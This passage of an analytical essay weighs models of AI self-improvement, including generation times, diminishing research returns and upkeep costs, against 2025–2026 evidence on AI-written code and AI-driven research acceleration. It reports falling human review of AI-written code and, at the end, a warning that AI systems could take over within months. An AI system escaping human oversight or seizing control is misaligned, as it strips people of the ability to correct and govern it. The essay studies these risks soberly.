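The models so far treat improvement as continuous, but an AI system usually has to finish, train and test a successor before it can benefit from it. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time. He illustrates its importance with a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory. Suppose AI systems take over the research that doubles computing speed every two years. Once the speed has doubled, they work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, which fits infinitely many doublings into four years.

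That result requires the generation time to shrink toward zero. If no cycle can take less than three months, the acceleration ends after 3.75 years, and speed then doubles every three months. A sixteenfold increase each year is still very fast, but it is exponential growth, so there is no date at which capability becomes infinite. Ord proves that a minimum generation time rules out such a date even if each cycle brings a larger improvement than the last, although growth can then be faster than exponential.

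Some recurring upkeep work could set a minimum generation time. If a change shows its value only in projects that last a month, a fair test of it takes at least a month, unless the system finds a quicker measure that predicts the result. Training also sets a minimum, since the longest current runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. PRODIGY, by contrast, could store a new rule almost at once and use it on the next problem, so its slowdown is not evidence about how far generation times can fall.

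### Thorstad and falling research productivity

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad rejects the claim that artificial agents' general intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate through self-improvement and cause a discontinuity in human history. One of his main reasons is that ideas get harder to find. He relies on the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that sustaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971.

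The best-known example from Bloom and colleagues, an 18-fold fall in the productivity of chip research, is compatible with very high returns in the sense that matters for acceleration. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times over those 43 years, while research effort doubled only a little over four times. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of output, which corresponds to an r of about 5. Chips did not design their successors, so this efficiency never fed back into the size of the research workforce. Bloom and colleagues measured effort by spending, which includes equipment, so r for labour alone would be lower.

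Other fields are much less favourable. For the United States economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' figures imply an r of roughly a third. Thorstad can also reply that transistors are the wrong output to count, because computers did not become proportionally more intelligent. This is a better objection than falling productivity alone, since an r above one matters little if the output being counted adds hardly any research ability.

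The utility problem supports Thorstad's premise to the extent that accumulated knowledge itself makes research harder. The economist Benjamin Jones has argued that this happens to people. In his work on the "burden of knowledge", inventors became older at their first invention, more specialised and more dependent on teams as there was more to learn. Learning the field is a recurring upkeep cost of human science because every new scientist has to do it. AI systems avoid part of this cost because a developer can copy a trained model in far less time than it takes to educate a person, but they still have to find and apply the right knowledge for each task.

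### Hanson and many small insights

Robin Hanson objects that most progress comes from many small innovations, each useful for a narrow range of tasks, so a project that finds one good idea about intelligence should not be expected to get far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky expects a few deep insights to matter more. The utility problem is more relevant to Hanson's view than to Yudkowsky's, because upkeep depends on how many items a system keeps as well as how much each is worth.

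In the earlier series, a system's first insight adds 10 points, the second 5, the third 3.3, and so on, so the gains shrink but their total grows without limit. If keeping each insight subtracts 0.1 points, however useful it is, the hundredth insight adds nothing on net and later ones do harm. The net gain therefore peaks at about 42 points. If the system halves this upkeep, it can use 200 insights, but the maximum net gain rises only to about 49 points.

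A fixed amount of upkeep per item thus turns slow but unlimited growth into growth with a ceiling. This is perhaps the clearest case of upkeep changing the form of an argument about returns. It is less clear whether real insights each add a fixed amount of upkeep. Someone who finds a general principle can often use it to replace a hundred special rules, and a neural network does not use more computation per answer for each fact it learns. PRODIGY could simplify its individual rules but could not combine them into a new theory, so its growing upkeep may reflect that limitation. Hanson's broader point, that one system is unlikely to find most of the insights alone, doesn't depend on upkeep.

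### Yampolskiy, McDermott and the limits of software

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has collected reasons why self-improving software must eventually reach a limit. Any program runs on hardware, and physics restricts how fast a given amount of matter can compute. Some problems also leave no room for improvement past a certain point. Once a program plays checkers perfectly, for example, greater intelligence cannot make it play better. For other problems, he expects further improvement to require more hardware because no clever method would be enough.

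These limits make an infinite explosion impossible, but they don't determine where growth ends. As Ord points out, capability could level off many orders of magnitude above its starting point, and a model of rapid growth would still be right over most of that range. The utility problem isn't evidence about Yampolskiy's ultimate limits either. A better matcher was enough to speed the Soar programs up again, so they had slowed down far below any physical limit.

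Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, tried to draw a stricter conclusion from the theory of computation. Chalmers had suggested that an explosion would follow if people created AI by an "extendible method", one that they or the AI could easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. McDermott replied in 2012 that no such method exists if P ≠ NP. This is the conjecture that some problems have solutions a computer can check quickly but cannot always find quickly, where "quickly" means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe it is true.

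In *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon accepted that P probably does not equal NP but argued that this matters little. McDermott's version of an extendible method must produce, at every step, a program that quickly solves every problem in a very hard class. An intelligence explosion, as they define it, needs only a program that improves itself until it vastly outperforms people. People don't solve every instance of such problems quickly, so a system could vastly outperform them without meeting McDermott's condition.

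Their reply is convincing about whether self-improvement can pass human ability, but it gives no reason to expect sustained returns along the way. Soar's history includes a small example of the same distinction. Matching its most general chunks remained NP-hard, but Tambe and colleagues' restricted rule language meant that Soar no longer had to solve the hard version of the problem.

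## Output and net progress when AI does AI research

Companies often describe AI's contribution to research by counting its output, such as lines of code, experiments or papers. Like a count of learned rules, these counts don't measure how much the output helps. Dispatcher-Soar learned more than 10,000 chunks, but only about a tenth of them applied to a later problem, and PRODIGY discarded most of its rules even though it had proved them correct. A thousand new lines of code can speed up a training run, do nothing, or take someone a week to repair. The growth models depend on the progress that remains after review, repair and maintenance.

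### Bottlenecks and upkeep

A bottleneck limits how much a team gains from writing changes faster. If the team can write 280 changes a month but review only 130, it releases 130, and writing more makes no difference. Upkeep subtracts from the gain, because each change takes time to maintain for as long as the team keeps it.

Suppose a team has 200 working days a month. Each change to its software takes one day to write, and then 0.01 days of maintenance every month from then on. The team starts at 200 changes a month and slows down as its software grows. At 20,000 changes, maintenance would take all its time. Now suppose AI halves the writing time but leaves maintenance as it was:

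| Month | New changes per month without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 400 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 181 | 327 | 1.8 |
| 36 | 140 | 195 | 1.4 |
| 69 | 100 | 101 | 1.0 |
| 120 | 60 | 36 | 0.6 |

The limit is still 20,000 changes, but the team with AI approaches it sooner. Anyone who measured only the first ten months would find the team almost twice as fast and could miss the maintenance. If AI also halved maintenance, the team would stay twice as fast throughout.

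Hiring reviewers removes a review bottleneck at once, but upkeep continues until someone simplifies the software or finds a quicker way to maintain it.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, as measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 196,212 of the company's pull requests, made by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

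The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Not all of that increase came from AI. He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and with their co-workers in the same month, and estimated that AI multiplied output by 1.46. That estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level, though these methods probably understate a gain that grows with use.

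Human review became a bottleneck, and the company got past it mainly by having people check less of the code. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The number of pull requests with a written human comment still increased by about two-thirds, but the number that no other person reviewed increased roughly ninefold.

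The evidence on upkeep is weaker. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones did not rise. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. But bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold and new features 2.1-fold, so the number of fixes per feature rose by about a quarter. He et al. could not tell whether the fixes were for old defects or for new ones in AI-written code. Their measures are evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but would not detect outages or code that works but is hard to maintain.

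AI also helped less with old code. Developers who started using it produced 44% more in repositories created since 2022 but only 12% more in older ones, and the 12% gain could be due to chance. If the gap exists because accumulated code is harder to work with, the gain in the newer repositories may shrink as they age. But the newer repositories also use more modern technology, which may explain the gap instead.

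### From written code to used software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied whether the gains in coding led to more released software, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They measured coding activity by commits, which are saved changes to a program. Autocomplete tools raised commits by 40%. The cumulative gain reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents. According to MIT Sloan, the 180% gain in coding came with only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage.

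They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. Suppose the two count equally and AI's contribution rises to 2.8 times its former level while human effort stays the same. Output then rises to

(½ × 2.8⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.24

times its former level. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it to only 1.26 times. The equal weights are an assumption, but they give a gain close to the observed 30%. In this example, better coding tools would add almost nothing until the remaining human steps also became faster.

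This is a severe bottleneck, but not evidence of upkeep, since releases still rose. The bottleneck also reflects how people and AI currently divide the work, so the elasticity could change if AI took over testing, design and the decision to release.

### Maintaining AI-written code

Studies of later maintenance disagree. *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros et al., 2026) examined how code written by agents changes over time. He et al. cite it as finding that this code has higher churn, meaning that developers later rewrite or delete more of it. The extra churn may be repair work, but developers may also rewrite such code more readily because replacing it takes little effort.

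Xu and colleagues found a clearer burden on experienced developers in open-source projects after GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, became available. The projects became more productive overall, but these developers reviewed 6.5% more code and wrote 19% less of their own. Hao He also led an earlier study of Cursor, an AI code editor, in open-source projects. The projects sped up only temporarily, while their code stayed more complex, and his group estimated that the added complexity contributed to the later slowdown. Of these studies, this is the closest parallel to the utility problem, because the complexity the projects had accumulated slowed further work.

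Markus Borg and colleagues, however, found no maintenance penalty for AI-assisted code in a controlled experiment where new developers extended code that others had written with or without AI. The experiment isolates the effect of AI better than the open-source results do, because projects that adopt AI may differ from those that don't. But it tested only a single added feature, so the open-source results are more relevant to upkeep as code accumulates over years. Together, the findings make higher upkeep plausible but far from certain.

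Software for AI research also gets less human review when AI helps write it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source projects from 224 organizations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use. The rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but weighting the analysis by contributor eliminated the gap, so it may mostly reflect who was using AI. Missing reviews could create maintenance work later if someone has to repair code that nobody understands.

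### What the AI companies measure

The most widely quoted figure from inside an AI company measures output. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code and that human review has become the constraint, which Anthropic calls a textbook example of Amdahl's law. Under that law, if writing code takes half of a project's time, even instant code writing can only double the project's speed.

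Other figures from Anthropic are smaller the more directly they measure research progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that code merged per engineer per day was about eight times its 2024 level, according to Cunningham and colleagues. In a separate survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. Anthropic also reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The 26% measures Claude's share of the work, so progress need not have risen by the same proportion.

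OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", its term for a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction. Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting a workday as eight hours. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly warns that this figure measures the work given to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace. An agent that runs for eight hours and fails adds as much to the total as one that succeeds.

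OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents completed the tasks that researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, which suggests that human attention is a bottleneck. Researchers also ran more experiments, but they had more computing power too. OpenAI doubts that overall progress will keep pace with these measures.

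Some of its evidence, which is partly anecdotal, suggests that agents are reducing upkeep as well as adding to it. Staff report that agents are good at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure. Attendance has fallen at several teams' office hours for researchers with technical problems, and one team has stopped holding them. However, Cunningham and colleagues note that recent models still had low success rates on complex debugging, though they often beat people at optimization problems.

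### Progress at Anthropic

The rate at which finished models improve is a better measure than code or agent hours because it already reflects failed experiments and time lost to repairs. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, studied Anthropic with extensive access to internal information. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports METR's finding that by October 2026 the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration attributable to AI. Anthropic's conclusion earlier in 2026 that there had been no sustained doubling of progress it could attribute to AI is now out of date.

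Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration that began in late 2025. If the pace doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its earlier level. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

This is the best available evidence that AI has increased net progress in AI research, but outsiders cannot fully check it. METR relied on Anthropic's internal index of capability, and Anthropic removed much of the data from the public report. Hyperdimensional, whose author works at OpenAI, relays the objection that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing faster than its models' capabilities. The result covers only well-specified tasks, which may be the easiest to improve.

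If METR is right, neither bottlenecks nor upkeep has canceled the gain so far. But the doubled pace is self-sustaining only if it would keep rising with no further growth in human labor or computing power.

### How strong the feedback is

By Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has added about 9% to research effort, short of the 15% that self-sustaining acceleration requires. The 9% comes from comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower. If research effort quadrupled over that range, the rise per point is ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.087. Multiplying this by the other two quantities in their condition gives the strength of the feedback as 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 ≈ 0.56, where 6.5 is the gain in index points per unit of algorithmic efficiency on a natural-log scale. The feedback would therefore have to be about 1.8 times stronger to sustain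 itself. The result depends heavily on the fourfold speedup, which came from the engineers' own estimates. In a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The same formula then gives:

| Assumed speedup over 16 index points | Strength of feedback | Further increase needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | 0.14 | 7.3× |
| 2× | 0.28 | 3.6× |
| 4× | 0.56 | 1.8× |
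| 12× | 1.0 | none |

The strength of the feedback also depends on the returns to research. Cunningham and colleagues put these at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs each roughly tripled every year, but they also cite an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year. That would raise the returns to about 2.1. With the fourfold speedup, the strength of the feedback would then be about 1.2, just enough to sustain acceleration. However, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, the returns are lower.

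They also suggest a way to estimate the rise in research effort per index point without surveys. It should equal the share of research spending that goes to running AI models, multiplied by a factor for how much a more capable model adds compared with running more copies of the old one. Estimates from 2023 put this factor at 0.15 to 0.3. To reach the threshold of about 0.15, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI at the higher value, and about all of it at the lower. This is only a rough check because the estimates are old, and no company had published the spending share it requires.

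Most of the limits that Cunningham and colleagues discuss are bottlenecks in human labor, computing power and data. Their model has no separate term for upkeep. A speedup measured from finished research would already account for upkeep, but one based on how fast engineers write code would not.

Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, written before METR's study of Anthropic, concludes that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. This puts its present strength at 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is self-sustaining, close to the result of Cunningham and colleagues' formula with the lower survey figure. Naam's case rests largely on diminishing returns, so it does not depend on upkeep growing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote the same month that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. The two claims are compatible if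 Amodei means that AI now helps to build better AI, since that can happen with feedback well below 1.

METR's findings have since led some observers to expect much faster progress. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas are more skeptical. They argue, in Noahpinion's summary, that AI progress has accelerated but each unit of it has required more research spending than the last. If so, part of the faster pace comes from larger budgets, and progress would slow if those budgets stopped growing.
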